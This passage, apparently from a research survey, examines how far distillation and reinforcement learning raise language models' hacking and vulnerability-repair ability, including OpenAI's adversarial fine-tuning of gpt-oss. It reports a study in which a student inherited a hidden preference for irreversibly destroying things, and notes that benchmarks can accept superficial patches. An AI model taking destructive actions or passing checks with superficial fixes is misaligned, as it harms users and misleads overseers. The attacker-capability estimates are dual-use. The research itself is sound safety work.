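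With standard defences turned off and a two-hour limit, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120. GLM-5.1, an earlier version of OpenAegis's teacher, solved four. GLM-5.1 declined 23 tasks on safety grounds, which explains only a small part of the difference. When the researchers turned on standard defences and repeated the successful tasks, Mythos Preview solved 45, GPT-5.5 solved 21, and GLM-5.1 solved none.

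A model can therefore be good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.6 as much better at identifying and repairing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, and said its success rate was near zero when it had to develop exploits by itself. OpenAegis's training also covers only triggering the crash, since a run counts as successful once its input passes the two-build check. Teaching exploitation the same way would require a teacher that succeeds at it fairly often, but GLM-5.1 succeeded on fewer than one task in 200.

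## Why did such training barely help OpenAI's gpt-oss?

Most of the student models described so far improved, some of them greatly. The clearest exception is gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI, which had far more computing power than the university teams. Before OpenAI released the model in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues trained it further on hacking exercises to estimate how capable a determined attacker could make it. They assumed the attacker had expert staff, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

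### Practice on 264 challenges

The training set consisted of 264 CTF challenges, which were high-school level, college level or unrated. The team trained the model on them with reinforcement learning, giving it a web browser and a Linux terminal with common security tools. To stop it from looking up solutions, they used OpenAI's closed model o3 to search for every website with writeups or source code for the challenges, then blocked those sites. They also blocked pages that contained a flag or, in most cases, a challenge's name, and saw no cheating through the browser.

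The team used Cybench to decide when to stop training and kept a set of professional-level challenges for the final test. They also tested the model on five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty. In the medium-difficulty network, the agent had to break into an online shop by exploiting several weaknesses in turn and moving between machines.

Training raised the score on professional challenges slightly, but the new score was within the old one's confidence interval, so the rise may be due to chance. No version of gpt-oss beat o3 on any of the hacking tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the trained model three percentage points below o3 on the professional challenges.

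Every model, including o3, scored zero on the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's two accounts differ on the results with hints. The paper says that all models scored zero unless they had hints, which implies that some attempts with hints succeeded. The model card says that no model solved any of the networks, even with a rough plan of the attack.

### The estimate of 367 attempts

OpenAI made 16 attempts at each CTF challenge and reported pass@12, the share solved within 12 attempts. Wallace and colleagues also estimated how many attempts it would take to solve 75% of the professional challenges. They fitted their scores to the formula

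$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and $\alpha$ describes how much repeated attempts resemble one another. If $\alpha$ is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is smaller, each extra attempt adds less because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. The fitted curve reaches 75% at 367 attempts. According to the formula, going from 50% to 75% multiplies the number of attempts by $2^{1/\alpha}$, which is at least 2.

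The estimate is rough because the formula assumes that the model would eventually solve every challenge, which may not be true of the hardest ones. If the curve rests on the same 16 attempts per challenge, it also extends far beyond the data. Wallace and colleagues point out that hundreds of attempts may be practical for someone searching published code on their own machines, but would probably expose an attacker on a live system.

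### Copying a precursor of o3

The team also tried supervised fine-tuning on another model's trajectories, the method behind Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo. An internal OpenAI model, a precursor to o3, attempted the high-school and unrated challenges from the training set. The team fine-tuned gpt-oss on the successful runs, but gpt-oss did not improve.

One possible reason was that the teacher wrote differently from gpt-oss. A student trained on text it would be unlikely to write may spend much of its training learning the teacher's phrasing. The team therefore had gpt-oss reword each message and trained it on the reworded runs, but this didn't help either. The paper doesn't report how many runs the training set contained, so it is hard to judge how strong this negative result is.

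Changing the scaffold helped only a little. In one version, gpt-oss proposed several commands at each step and chose the best. Neither this nor the fine-tuning gained more than four percentage points, and neither would have brought the model level with o3. Outside reviewers, including the AI evaluation group METR, recommended using stronger scaffolds more widely. OpenAI tried them in the hacking evaluations but declined to repeat all its tests with them because it expected little further gain.

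### OpenAI's explanation

Wallace and colleagues found that most failures came from weaknesses in general agentic ability and had little to do with security. The model misunderstood the time limits on its tools, waited for slow commands, and gave up too soon and guessed. It also called tools incorrectly, missed hints and abandoned promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively for agentic work, so the team was not surprised that further training on hacking exercises made little difference.

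Two other possible sources of improvement were missing. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, so training could not raise its score by reducing refusals. The browser was also little use. Even after training, the model did not try to browse in 74% of runs, and browsing found helpful information in only 4%.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because security exercises have corrected similar weaknesses in other models. Training on Cyber-Zero's runs made agents repeat themselves less, and Normann and colleagues' model learned through reinforcement learning to finish attacks before it ran out of rounds, so such training can improve time management. OpenAI's argument holds only if earlier training had already taught gpt-oss most of what these exercises could teach. Counts of each kind of failure before and after the extra training would help test this, but the paper gives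 only examples.

### Were there too few challenges?

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and uneven, with many cryptography puzzles and no previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software. But the number of puzzles alone can't explain the result, because CTF-Dojo took its training runs from almost the same number (274) and Qwen3-32B gained about ten percentage points.

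*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that an even smaller training set helped. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B attempted 54 InterCode-CTF tasks once each and was then fine-tuned on its own 33 successful runs. On 36 other tasks from the same collection, it outscored the original model however many attempts the two were allowed. It had no teacher model, and the only outside information it received was whether each flag was correct.

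These students were weaker than gpt-oss, and the puzzles were often easier. As a stronger model, gpt-oss may have learned nothing from many of OpenAI's 264 challenges. The original gpt-oss already did well on high-school challenges, and OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on them because they are too easy. In a method like GRPO, a model learns as little when its attempts at a challenge all succeed as when they all fail. Only the challenges that gpt-oss solved sometimes but not always would have been useful, and there could have been far fewer than 264 of them.

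Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes one way to deal with this. When training its large models, the company discarded groups of attempts that all passed or all failed. Xiaomi also trained a small student, Qwen3.5-9B, first by fine-tuning it on data from its MiMo models and then by reinforcement learning on about 1,000 tasks that involved reproducing known vulnerabilities. The student's score on a small in-house test rose from 5.7% to 31.3% after fine-tuning, and to 47.0% after reinforcement learning.

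Xiaomi's reinforcement learning used roughly four times as many tasks as OpenAI's and added 15.7 points. However, the test tasks were the same kind as the training tasks, and the original student could solve hardly any of them. Having too few useful challenges is still a reasonable explanation for part of OpenAI's result, but Xiaomi's experiment does not isolate the effect of having more.

### The teacher's style and the teacher's lead

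Rewording a run changes its language but keeps the teacher's decisions. The student still trains on a sequence of commands it might not have chosen and gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Alternatively, the student can make its own attempts while the teacher supplies the probabilities it would give to each next token. *CT0* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) used this approach to train a model based on Qwen3.5-4B for the security company Alias Robotics. The model solved 36 of 171 smaller tasks taken from Cybench challenges, up from 13 before training. It had only five steps per task, so part of the gain may come from solving tasks in fewer steps.

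But a difference in style is unlikely to be the main reason gpt-oss gained so little. It also gained little in the reinforcement learning experiment, where it practised on its own attempts with no teacher. In other work, students have learned from quite different teachers. OpenAegis, built on a Qwen model, learned from GLM 5.2, and Normann and colleagues' Qwen student learned from DeepSeek. In CyberForge, Lbath and colleagues trained Gemma 4 students of three sizes on runs by either a Gemma model or OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and they report that the students kept some of their gains in a different test environment.

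How far the teacher outperforms the student may matter more than the teacher's style. After training, gpt-oss was three points behind o3 on professional challenges. The gain from training was small, so gpt-oss was probably not far behind before training either, and a precursor to o3 may have had little to teach it. By contrast, Normann and colleagues' teacher almost always succeeded, while their student failed more than half the time before training.

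The students in Cyber-Zero and CyberFactory outperformed their teachers, but those teachers had hints or a written procedure while producing the training runs. Wallace and colleagues report no such help for their teacher, and they took its successful runs from the easier and unrated challenges. Those runs may have contained few decisions that gpt-oss would have gotten wrong.

### What the test could detect

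A small improvement could also have gone unnoticed. Wallace and colleagues say that some of their confidence intervals are several percentage points wide. They label the intervals as 95%, but according to a footnote they run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which makes them 90% intervals. True 95% intervals would be wider and overlap more.

The intervals also leave out some of the uncertainty. The team calculated them by resampling the attempts at each challenge, so they reflect how much the score depends on luck in individual runs, but not how much it depends on which challenges are in the test. The CTF test set has just over 100 challenges, and the professional ones are only part of it.

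Noise on this scale could hide a gain of three or four points. It is much less likely to hide one as large as OpenAegis's 28.5 points on CyberGym, so it doesn't explain why gpt-oss didn't make a large gain.

Pass@12 could hide an improvement in reliability, because a score that allows 12 attempts rises little when a model solves the same tasks more consistently. In the terminal experiment by Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, reinforcement learning after standard fine-tuning made the student more reliable but did not widen the range of tasks it could solve.

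Wei and colleagues found a similar trade-off. When they trained their student for longer on the same 33 runs, it solved more of the practice tasks on the first attempt but gained less from further attempts, because its solutions had become less varied. OpenAI's training may likewise have made gpt-oss more reliable without letting it solve many new challenges. A comparison at pass@1 would test for this. Greater reliability would matter to an attacker who has only one chance against a live system.

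### Gains for a few dollars

Wei and colleagues also asked how much an attacker could improve an agent with eight hours on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor. Those eight hours cost less than $36. Their agent initially solved 58% of the 36 test tasks in a single attempt, and the best method raised this to at least 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%.

Most of this improvement came from repeated attempts rather than training. In the best method, the agent retried a failed task with advice that the same model had written about what to do differently. The budget allowed up to 15 such attempts, or 33 ordinary ones, so the 40% figure compares one attempt with many. OpenAI's scores already allowed for 12 attempts, so they included much of this kind of gain before training began.

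Fine-tuning on the 33 runs took 7.1 of the eight hours, including the time to collect the runs and test the result, which left time for at most three further attempts. Training is more attractive when an attacker can't try again, for example because a website locks an account after several wrong passwords. Even then, letting the agent take more turns improved it with less computing time, though the benefit levelled off at 40 turns, after about 2.5 hours.

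A later comparison of security agents, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), also found that success on Cybench rose steadily with the amount spent on each attempt. A fair estimate of what training adds therefore requires the same test-time budget for the trained and untrained models.

The students that did improve vary widely in size and in the amount of training they received.

| Student | Test | Before | After | Reported scale of training |
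|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (CTF-Dojo) | 323 CTF puzzles | 22.0% | 31.9% | 486 runs |
| Qwen3.5-4B (*CT0*) | 171 parts of Cybench challenges | 7.6% | 21.1% | About 314 GPU-hours for the whole project |
| Qwen3.5-9B (Xiaomi) | In-house vulnerability test | 5.7% | 47.0% | 11 billion tokens of security data, then about 1,000 practice tasks |
| Qwen 3.5-397B (OpenAegis) | CyberGym | 29.6% | 58.1% | 256 graphics processors, time not stated |

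The tests differ too much to rank these methods by value for money. Still, three of the four students started below 25%, where modestly better working habits may be enough to solve many more tasks. The students that Zhuo and colleagues trained for Cyber-Zero also started low.

### A strong model that did improve

The OpenAegis results are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's explanation. The original Qwen 3.5 was already large and capable, yet it gained 28.5 points from supervised fine-tuning alone. Xiaomi's larger models also kept improving on its vulnerability test during reinforcement learning. That training cost $2.6 million for one model and $0.9 million for the other, and 4% of the tasks were in cybersecurity. A model can evidently be good at agentic work in general and still have a lot to learn about a particular kind of security work.

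The contents of the training runs may explain why OpenAegis gained so much more than gpt-oss. Yang and colleagues gave their teacher a procedure, and the resulting runs showed the student a way of working that it had apparently not learned in earlier training. OpenAI's teacher may have worked much like gpt-oss, since OpenAI trained both.

The tests also differ. CyberGym's tasks all ask for an input that triggers a described flaw, so one good procedure can help with hundreds of them. CTF challenges vary more, and a method for breaking a cipher is little help in attacking a website. *Feyospace-v1* (Li et al., 2026) reports average improvements of 23.76% on CyberGym and 10.49% on CTF challenges for the same three trained models. Some of OpenAegis's advantage could also come from overlap between its training tasks and CyberGym, which Yang and colleagues do not rule out.

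OpenAI's explanation therefore holds only in a narrower form. Extensive earlier training leaves a model less to gain from exercises that use the same skills, though the model can still improve. On CTF challenges, gpt-oss was already close to its teacher, and many of the training challenges were probably too easy for it, so the study is weak evidence about how much further training could improve it at other kinds of security work. Wallace and colleagues did not train or test gpt-oss on reproducing vulnerabilities in real software, a task on which both Qwen 3.5 and Xiaomi's small student improved greatly.

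## What does the student take over from its teacher?

A student may score higher after training because it has learned to submit work in the right format, to check that work before finishing, or to solve problems it previously couldn't. The best evidence for distinguishing these explanations comes from CyberForge, which Lbath and colleagues, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and two universities, released in August 2026. CyberForge compares how the models worked, as well as how they scored, before and after training. It uses a defensive task, repairing vulnerable programs.

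### Planting flaws to repair

The team needed many flawed programs that a computer could test, so they had an AI agent plant small flaws in real C and C++ projects. In Google's image compressor Guetzli, for example, the agent deleted one line that checked whether a file contained as many bytes as it declared. The team kept a flaw only if the project's own tests still passed and some input triggered the flaw in the altered program but not in the original. Of 16,172 attempts, 1,034 met these conditions.

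Two teachers, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma 4 31B, then tried to repair the programs without internet access. GPT-5.4-mini produced 1,194 successful runs and Gemma 4 31B produced 880. The students were Gemma 4 31B, Gemma 4 12B and Gemma 4 E4B, the smallest. Each student was trained separately on each teacher's successful runs, which made six pairings. In one of them, Gemma 4 31B was trained on its own runs.

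Before training, the team edited the runs to match the main test. They replaced some commands with ones the test environment accepts and split the runs into one command per turn. Part of the students' gain on that test may therefore come from training with its tools.

### Six pairings, two tests

The main test was 150 tasks from SEC-bench, all in C and C++. The second test used 230 vulnerabilities from *PATCHEVAL* (2025) in Go, JavaScript and Python, none of which appeared in the training runs. The figures are the percentages of tasks solved, and for PatchEval they use the stricter of two criteria.

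| Student | Test | Untrained | Taught by Gemma 4 31B | Taught by GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | SEC-bench | 6.0 | 10.7 | 9.3 |
| Gemma 4 12B | SEC-bench | 8.7 | 16.0 | 16.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | SEC-bench | 58.0 | 64.7 | 72.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | PatchEval | 2.6 | 5.2 | 9.1 |
| Gemma 4 12B | PatchEval | 3.9 | 6.1 | 12.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | PatchEval | 12.2 | 12.4 | 14.8 |

On SEC-bench, the best student solved two fewer tasks than its teacher, GPT-5.4-mini, which scored 74.0%. Training closed 92% of the gap between them, but the teacher is well below the frontier. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *PatchBench* that OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol passes 97.3% of the full set of 300 SEC-bench tasks.

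Shen and colleagues also give reasons to distrust the absolute scores. SEC-bench tests a repair with one input that used to crash the program, and an agent can stop that crash without removing its cause. Checking only one input inflated the scores of 11 agents by a factor of 1.83 on average on their own, stricter benchmark. About a quarter of the agents' SEC-bench patches also closely resembled the developers' own, perhaps because the models remembered them. These problems affect trained and untrained models alike, so the differences between them are more reliable than the scores. But CyberForge accepted the teachers' runs on similar evidence, so its students may have learned some superficial repairs.

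All six pairings also improved on PatchEval, so the students had learned more than the details of C and C++. The self-taught 31B model gained only 0.2 points, however, which is less than one task. In *CVE-Factory*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on repair runs from more than 1,000 automatically built tasks. Its score rose from 5.3% to 35.8% on their own repair benchmark, and from 12.5% to 31.3% on Terminal-Bench, which tests general command-line tasks. Knowledge of particular vulnerabilities would be little help with those tasks, so the student had probably learned a better way of working.

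### Checking a repair and getting it right

Lbath and colleagues split the SEC-bench score into two parts:

$$\text{score} = c\,q_v + (1-c)\,q_u$$

Here $c$ is the share of tasks on which the agent checks its edit, for instance by rerunning the program. It solves a share $q_v$ of the tasks where it checks and a share $q_u$ of the rest.

The untrained 12B model mostly edited blind. Among the runs in which it edited anything, the median run had 14 edit commands, yet it checked an edit on only 20.7% of tasks. Training raised $c$ to 82.7%, while $q_v$ stayed about the same. Rates of about 19% for $q_v$ and 6% for $q_u$ would reproduce both of its scores:

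$$0.207 \times 19\% + 0.793 \times 6\% \approx 8.7\%$$

$$0.827 \times 19\% + 0.173 \times 6\% \approx 16.7\%$$

On this account the student became no better at the tasks it checked and gained by checking far more of them.

Before training, the 31B model checked its edits on 139 of the 150 tasks. It solved 87 of those and none of the others, so its $q_v$ was 62.6%. After training on GPT-5.4-mini's runs, it checked its edits on every task and solved 72.7%. Solving the 11 extra tasks at the old rate would have added 4.6 points. The other 10.1 points, about two-thirds of the gain, came from solving more of the tasks it checked, which is an improvement in repair itself.

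The formula is true by definition, so it doesn't prove that checking caused the 12B model's gain. Training also reduced the number of tasks on which that model made formatting errors from 38 to two with one teacher and to none with the other, and a malformed answer can fail even if the repair is good. But a steady $q_v$ may hide some progress. If the untrained model reached the checking stage mainly on easier tasks, the trained model would need more skill to keep the same success rate across four times as many tasks.

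Checking also has a limited effect unless the agent is good at it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei et al., 2026) studied ten agents on general terminal tasks. The agents checked a finished solution more than 99% of the time, but noticed only 61% of the wrong solutions and fixed only 49% of those. For capable agents, then, $c$ is already close to its maximum. To improve further, they have to choose checks that would expose their mistakes and know what to do when a check exposes one.

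### Copied habits

GPT-5.4-mini made a change and tested it in a single command in 51% of its turns, compared with 7% to 11% for the untrained students. After training on GPT-5.4-mini's runs, the 12B student did so in 55% of turns, up from 7%, and the 31B student in 22%, up from 9%. Students of the same sizes that learned from Gemma did not pick up the habit, so it must have come from the teacher's runs and not from training in general. Yang, Li and colleagues similarly found that OpenAegis followed its teacher's written procedure without being shown it.

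The habits a student copies from its teacher may not help it solve more tasks. The two 12B students differed greatly in how often they combined writing and testing, but their SEC-bench scores differed by only one task.

In software engineering, too, a student took over some of its teacher's habits. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared how often different agents take each kind of action, using a distance that is zero when the patterns are identical. SWE-agent-LM-32B, one of the software agents that did badly on CTF puzzles before security training, learned from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The distance between the two was 0.25, about half the distance between different generations of the same model family (0.52). Both had an unusually strong tendency to create a file and then immediately run a test. But the student's successful runs resembled its teacher's work only slightly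 more than its failed runs did, so resemblance to the teacher only weakly predicted success.

Some habits do matter. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested one directly. They trained Qwen3-32B on 8,100 terminal runs by DeepSeek-V3.2, and it scored 20.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. When they masked every turn in which the teacher only inspected something, such as a folder or a file's contents, the student scored 13.8%.

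This version also removed about 40% of the turns the student trained on, which could explain part of the fall. A second comparison held that number constant: masking turns in which the teacher inspected the files it was about to change lowered the score to about 17%, while masking the same number of observation turns at random lowered it to 19.1%. The student could still see what the teacher found, but this evidently did not make up for the missing training on how to inspect files.

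Students can also acquire habits that nobody chose to teach. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a small teacher model to prefer deleting things, then had it carry out harmless tasks. They discarded every run that mentioned deletion and trained a student on the rest. In a simulated office system, the student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of test episodes, compared with 6.4% for the untrained model. A control student, whose teacher had learned to prefer reversible actions, did so in 11.2%.

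Dang and colleagues created this bias deliberately. Its effect varied widely between training runs, and on Terminal-Bench it was too small to distinguish from chance. Still, the usual filter for security runs tests only whether the agent succeeded, so it would let through any careless habit that didn't stop the teacher from finishing the task.

### Small students lose old abilities

Lbath and colleagues also tracked individual SEC-bench tasks. The table covers the students that learned from GPT-5.4-mini. Its last column counts only the tasks that the teacher could solve and the untrained student could not.

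| Student | Tasks solved before training | Still solved afterwards | Share of the teacher's extra tasks gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 9 | 0 | 14% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 13 | 4 | 18% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87 | 79 | 62% |

After training, the smallest student could no longer solve any of the nine tasks it had solved before, and its 14 new solutions were all on tasks its teacher could also solve. The largest student lost only eight tasks, and it solved ten that neither it nor its teacher had solved before. Some gains and losses would occur even without training, because a weak model often solves different tasks when it tries again. But chance doesn't explain why the largest student learned to solve so many more of the tasks its teacher could solve. Lbath and colleagues conclude that the limit was the student's capacity rather than the training data.

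Other experiments partly support this. Luo, Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 students on more than 7,000 complete terminal runs by GLM-5.2. The 9B student gained only 1.1 points on terminal tasks, and its score on SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test, fell from 62.0% to 36.1%. The 27B student gained 8.6 points on terminal tasks and lost 6.4 on SWE-bench Verified. Yang, Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3 students on 2,500 failed runs by DeepSeek-V3.2. Qwen3-32B rose from 3.4% to 16.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, while Qwen3-8B rose only from 2.5% to 3.5%.

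Size is only part of the explanation, because a different way of using the teacher helped the small student much more. Luo, Wei and colleagues had the student write a first solution, which the teacher then checked and repaired. They trained the student only on the teacher's part. With runs on the same tasks, the 9B student gained 9.7 points on terminal tasks and lost only 2.2 on software repair. It could therefore learn a good deal from this teacher, but apparently not by imitating the teacher's whole approach from the first command.

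Training on too few runs can also leave the student worse than no training. Lbath and colleagues trained the 12B model on 220, 440 and 880 of Gemma's runs, and it scored 3.6%, 12.1% and 16.0%. The score with 220 runs was less than half the model's score without training (8.7%). They suggest that a set this small cannot teach the workflow. It may be enough to disrupt the model's old way of working without establishing a new one. The smallest training sets in Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo also lowered some scores. The 12B model's score was still rising at 880 runs.

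### How much of the gain needs a stronger teacher?

Gemma 4 31B gained 6.7 points on SEC-bench when trained on its own successful runs, and 14.7 when trained on GPT-5.4-mini's runs. So a little under half of the larger gain was available without a stronger teacher, from the practice tasks and a check on which attempts had worked. The rest cannot all be credited to GPT-5.4-mini's greater ability, because it also supplied 36% more runs. Gemma's attempts used about $31 of electricity, while GPT-5.4-mini's cost the team about $739 in payments to OpenAI.

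Only this pairing is true self-teaching. Gemma 4 31B was already much stronger than the two smaller students, and replacing it as their teacher with GPT-5.4-mini made little difference on SEC-bench. The 12B student solved one more task and the smallest two fewer. Evidently, once a teacher is far enough ahead of its student, a more capable one adds little.

On PatchEval, however, the self-taught 31B model hardly improved. The 12B student scored 12.8% with GPT-5.4-mini as its teacher but 6.1% with Gemma, although the teachers' own scores were almost equal, at 13.0% and 12.2%. The teachers' success on such tasks therefore cannot explain the difference between the students. Either the extra runs helped, or GPT-5.4-mini's way of working was more useful in unfamiliar languages.

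Yang, Tao and colleagues offer better evidence that a teacher's way of working matters, because they gave four teachers the same tasks and used the same number of successful runs from each. Claude Opus 4.6 was the strongest teacher, scoring 69.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but the students trained on its runs were the weakest. The best students came from DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored only 39.3%.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Average turns per run | Qwen3-8B student | Qwen3-32B student |
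|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 3.8 | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 7.3 | 10.5% | 20.6% |

Opus solved the tasks in few turns and rarely inspected a file before changing it, so its runs contained little of the investigation that a weaker model needs to learn. Training on the longest successful DeepSeek runs worked slightly less well than training on the shortest ones for the same tasks, so longer runs were not better in themselves. When the team told Opus to inspect its surroundings before acting, the 32B student trained on its runs scored about four points higher, nearly matching DeepSeek's student.

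A model can therefore get a substantial part of the gain without a stronger teacher, at least on tasks like those in the training set. A higher-scoring teacher can even be a worse choice. But self-teaching doesn't help on tasks that the model never solves.

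## Why might agentic skill transfer more easily than factual knowledge?

The habits that students copied, such as checking a repair or inspecting a file before changing it, are skills rather than facts. This fits a more general claim that training a student on a fixed number of a teacher's runs closes more of the gap between them in skill than in knowledge. Skill here means choosing sensible commands, noticing when they fail and changing approach, while knowledge includes facts such as which version of a program contains a particular flaw.

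A student model that learns its teacher's skill won't necessarily generalise to unfamiliar tasks. Normann and colleagues' student, for example, learned the skill but usually failed on the unfamiliar Docker scenario.

Skill and knowledge are also hard to separate. In the note.txt puzzle, the agent needed the skill of trying a new idea after a failure and the knowledge that an equals sign at the end of a text suggests base64.

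Agentic skill may transfer more easily than factual knowledge because procedures recur in training runs more often than facts do, the student model may already be able to carry out the individual steps, and an agent can look up or test facts it has not learned.

### How often procedures and facts recur

In almost every run, the agent follows the same basic procedure of inspecting something, trying an idea, reading the result and adjusting. A fact such as one device's default password may appear in only one run. The student therefore trains on the procedure thousands of times but on the fact only a few times.

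In Milner and colleagues' analysis of six strong models, the agents spent 52% of their steps on reconnaissance and 15% on exploitation. Both phases were repetitive. A small set of techniques accounted for most of the work in each, and 40% of exploitation steps consisted of writing and running a script. Working out what was wrong with the target took only 19% of the steps but involved a much wider range of techniques, which depended on the type of puzzle. Specific knowledge probably matters most in this phase, where a student model would also see each technique least often.

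A similar difference appears in how models learn from ordinary text during pretraining. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated how strongly each of 5 million pretraining documents had influenced the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. A document that influenced the answer to one question about the slope of a line tended to influence answers to other slope questions too, while the answer to each factual question depended mostly on its own set of documents.

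The team also searched for the answer to each question in its 500 most influential documents. For the smaller model, they found the answers to 55% of the factual questions but to almost none of the reasoning questions. The models had apparently learned a method for the reasoning questions instead of memorising solutions. However, the reasoning questions were simple mathematics, so the study supports the argument about hacking only by analogy.

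### What fits into 16 million tokens

CTF-Dojo's training set shows how little room for facts there can be. At 32,768 tokens each, its 486 runs would contain

$$486 \times 32{,}768 = 15{,}925{,}248$$

tokens, or about 16 million. This is an upper limit, because many runs end sooner. Much of each run is also tool output, which the standard loss ignores.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how the number of times each fact appears in training affects how much factual information a model stores. They trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people, with details such as birth dates and employers. The models stored about 2 bits of information per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times, and about 1 bit per weight when each appeared 100 times.

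Suppose it takes 20 tokens to state a fact. Presenting it 1,000 times uses 20,000 tokens, so 16 million tokens can hold about 800 facts and nothing else, or about 8,000 if each is presented 100 times. CTF-Dojo kept at most two runs per puzzle, so a fact that mattered to only one puzzle would be presented far fewer than 100 times, even if the runs mentioned it several times and training repeated the data.

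Surrounding text makes facts even harder to store. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven tokens of useless text with every useful one, models that saw each fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful information as models trained without it. The loss was much smaller when models saw each fact 1,000 times. Trajectories contain occasional facts among pages of logs, so they are probably closer to this mixture than to a clean set of biographies.

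These figures are only a rough guide, because Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much a model can store in total, not the minimum number of presentations needed to learn a single fact. A model can memorise some facts after far fewer presentations. The main limit is the lack of repetition in the training set rather than the student's capacity. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 32 billion weights could hold 64 billion bits, far more than a few hundred runs could supply.

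Cyber-Zero provides similar evidence. Its training set had 9,464 runs, nearly 20 times as many as CTF-Dojo's, and covered far more puzzles. At the same maximum length, those runs would hold up to 310 million tokens. Yet its largest student solved only five more test tasks than CTF-Dojo's. If new facts had been the main benefit of training, the gap should have been bigger. However, Cyber-Zero simulated its terminals, which may have offset some of the benefit of the extra data.

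A small student also has less room for facts than a large teacher, and better training methods don't seem to change this. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity. One inspiration was the names of puzzles in a Chinese CTF contest, which a model has to remember because it can't work them out. Across 93 open-weight models, parameter count accounted for 91% of the variation in scores, which rose steadily with the logarithm of size.

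Newer models are much better at reasoning tasks than older models of the same size. If factual recall had improved as quickly, recall scores at a given size would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Li estimated a rise of 0.13 points a month, too small to distinguish from zero. A student can therefore learn to work like a teacher many times its size, but it probably can't store all of the teacher's rarer facts. Li compared finished models and did not train any on trajectories, so the study provides evidence about what a student can store, not how quickly it learns.

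### Early experiments with copied answers

The best-known evidence that imitation doesn't pass on knowledge is *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023), which trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the best model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

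The students had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model also used one 13% of the time, and the trained model did 81% of the time. Training did not improve the students' factual knowledge. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, a test of general knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Training | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
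|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| A broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 factual questions with ChatGPT's answers | 22 | 27 |

The last row, where the 13B model closes 64% of the gap to ChatGPT on a test of facts, probably does not contradict the claim. ChatGPT generated the training questions separately, so most of them probably did not contain the answers to the test. The student more likely learned to give short factual answers using what it already knew. Gudibande and colleagues similarly concluded that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to extract its own knowledge.

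The broad training did not improve coding or problem solving either, so a student model doesn't automatically gain skill by copying a stronger model's text. One possible reason is that a chat answer contains only the finished solution, without the commands, errors and corrections that a trajectory records.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied new facts more directly in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked Google's PaLM 2-S thousands of questions, each many times, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

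The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions usually peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned them all, so a fact does not always need 1,000 presentations. But when the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on questions the original model had answered reliably fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes.

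A later paper, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), describes a possible mechanism from related work, in which a model that has learned new facts becomes more likely to give those facts as answers, even in unrelated contexts.

A security trajectory could cause a similar problem. If the teacher has memorized a device's default password and enters it without explanation, a student that hasn't memorized it may learn to guess. The harm is probably smaller for an agent than for a chatbot, since the machine will reject a wrong password and the agent can try something else. Training on the teacher's full reasoning, which worked best for Normann and colleagues, may also reduce the risk.

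### Organising what the student already knows

If a student model learned the individual commands and common types of flaw during pretraining, it only has to learn from the trajectories when to apply that knowledge, so a few examples might be enough.

*LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a large gain on agentic tasks from training on only 78 examples. The examples are records of GPT-5 and four doctoral students working together on programming and research tasks. They average 42,400 tokens each, or about 3.3 million in total. Training on them raised the open-weight model GLM-4.5's score from 45.1% to 73.5% on AgencyBench, a set of ten long tasks. Training the same model on 10,000 examples from another collection raised its score to only 47.8%.

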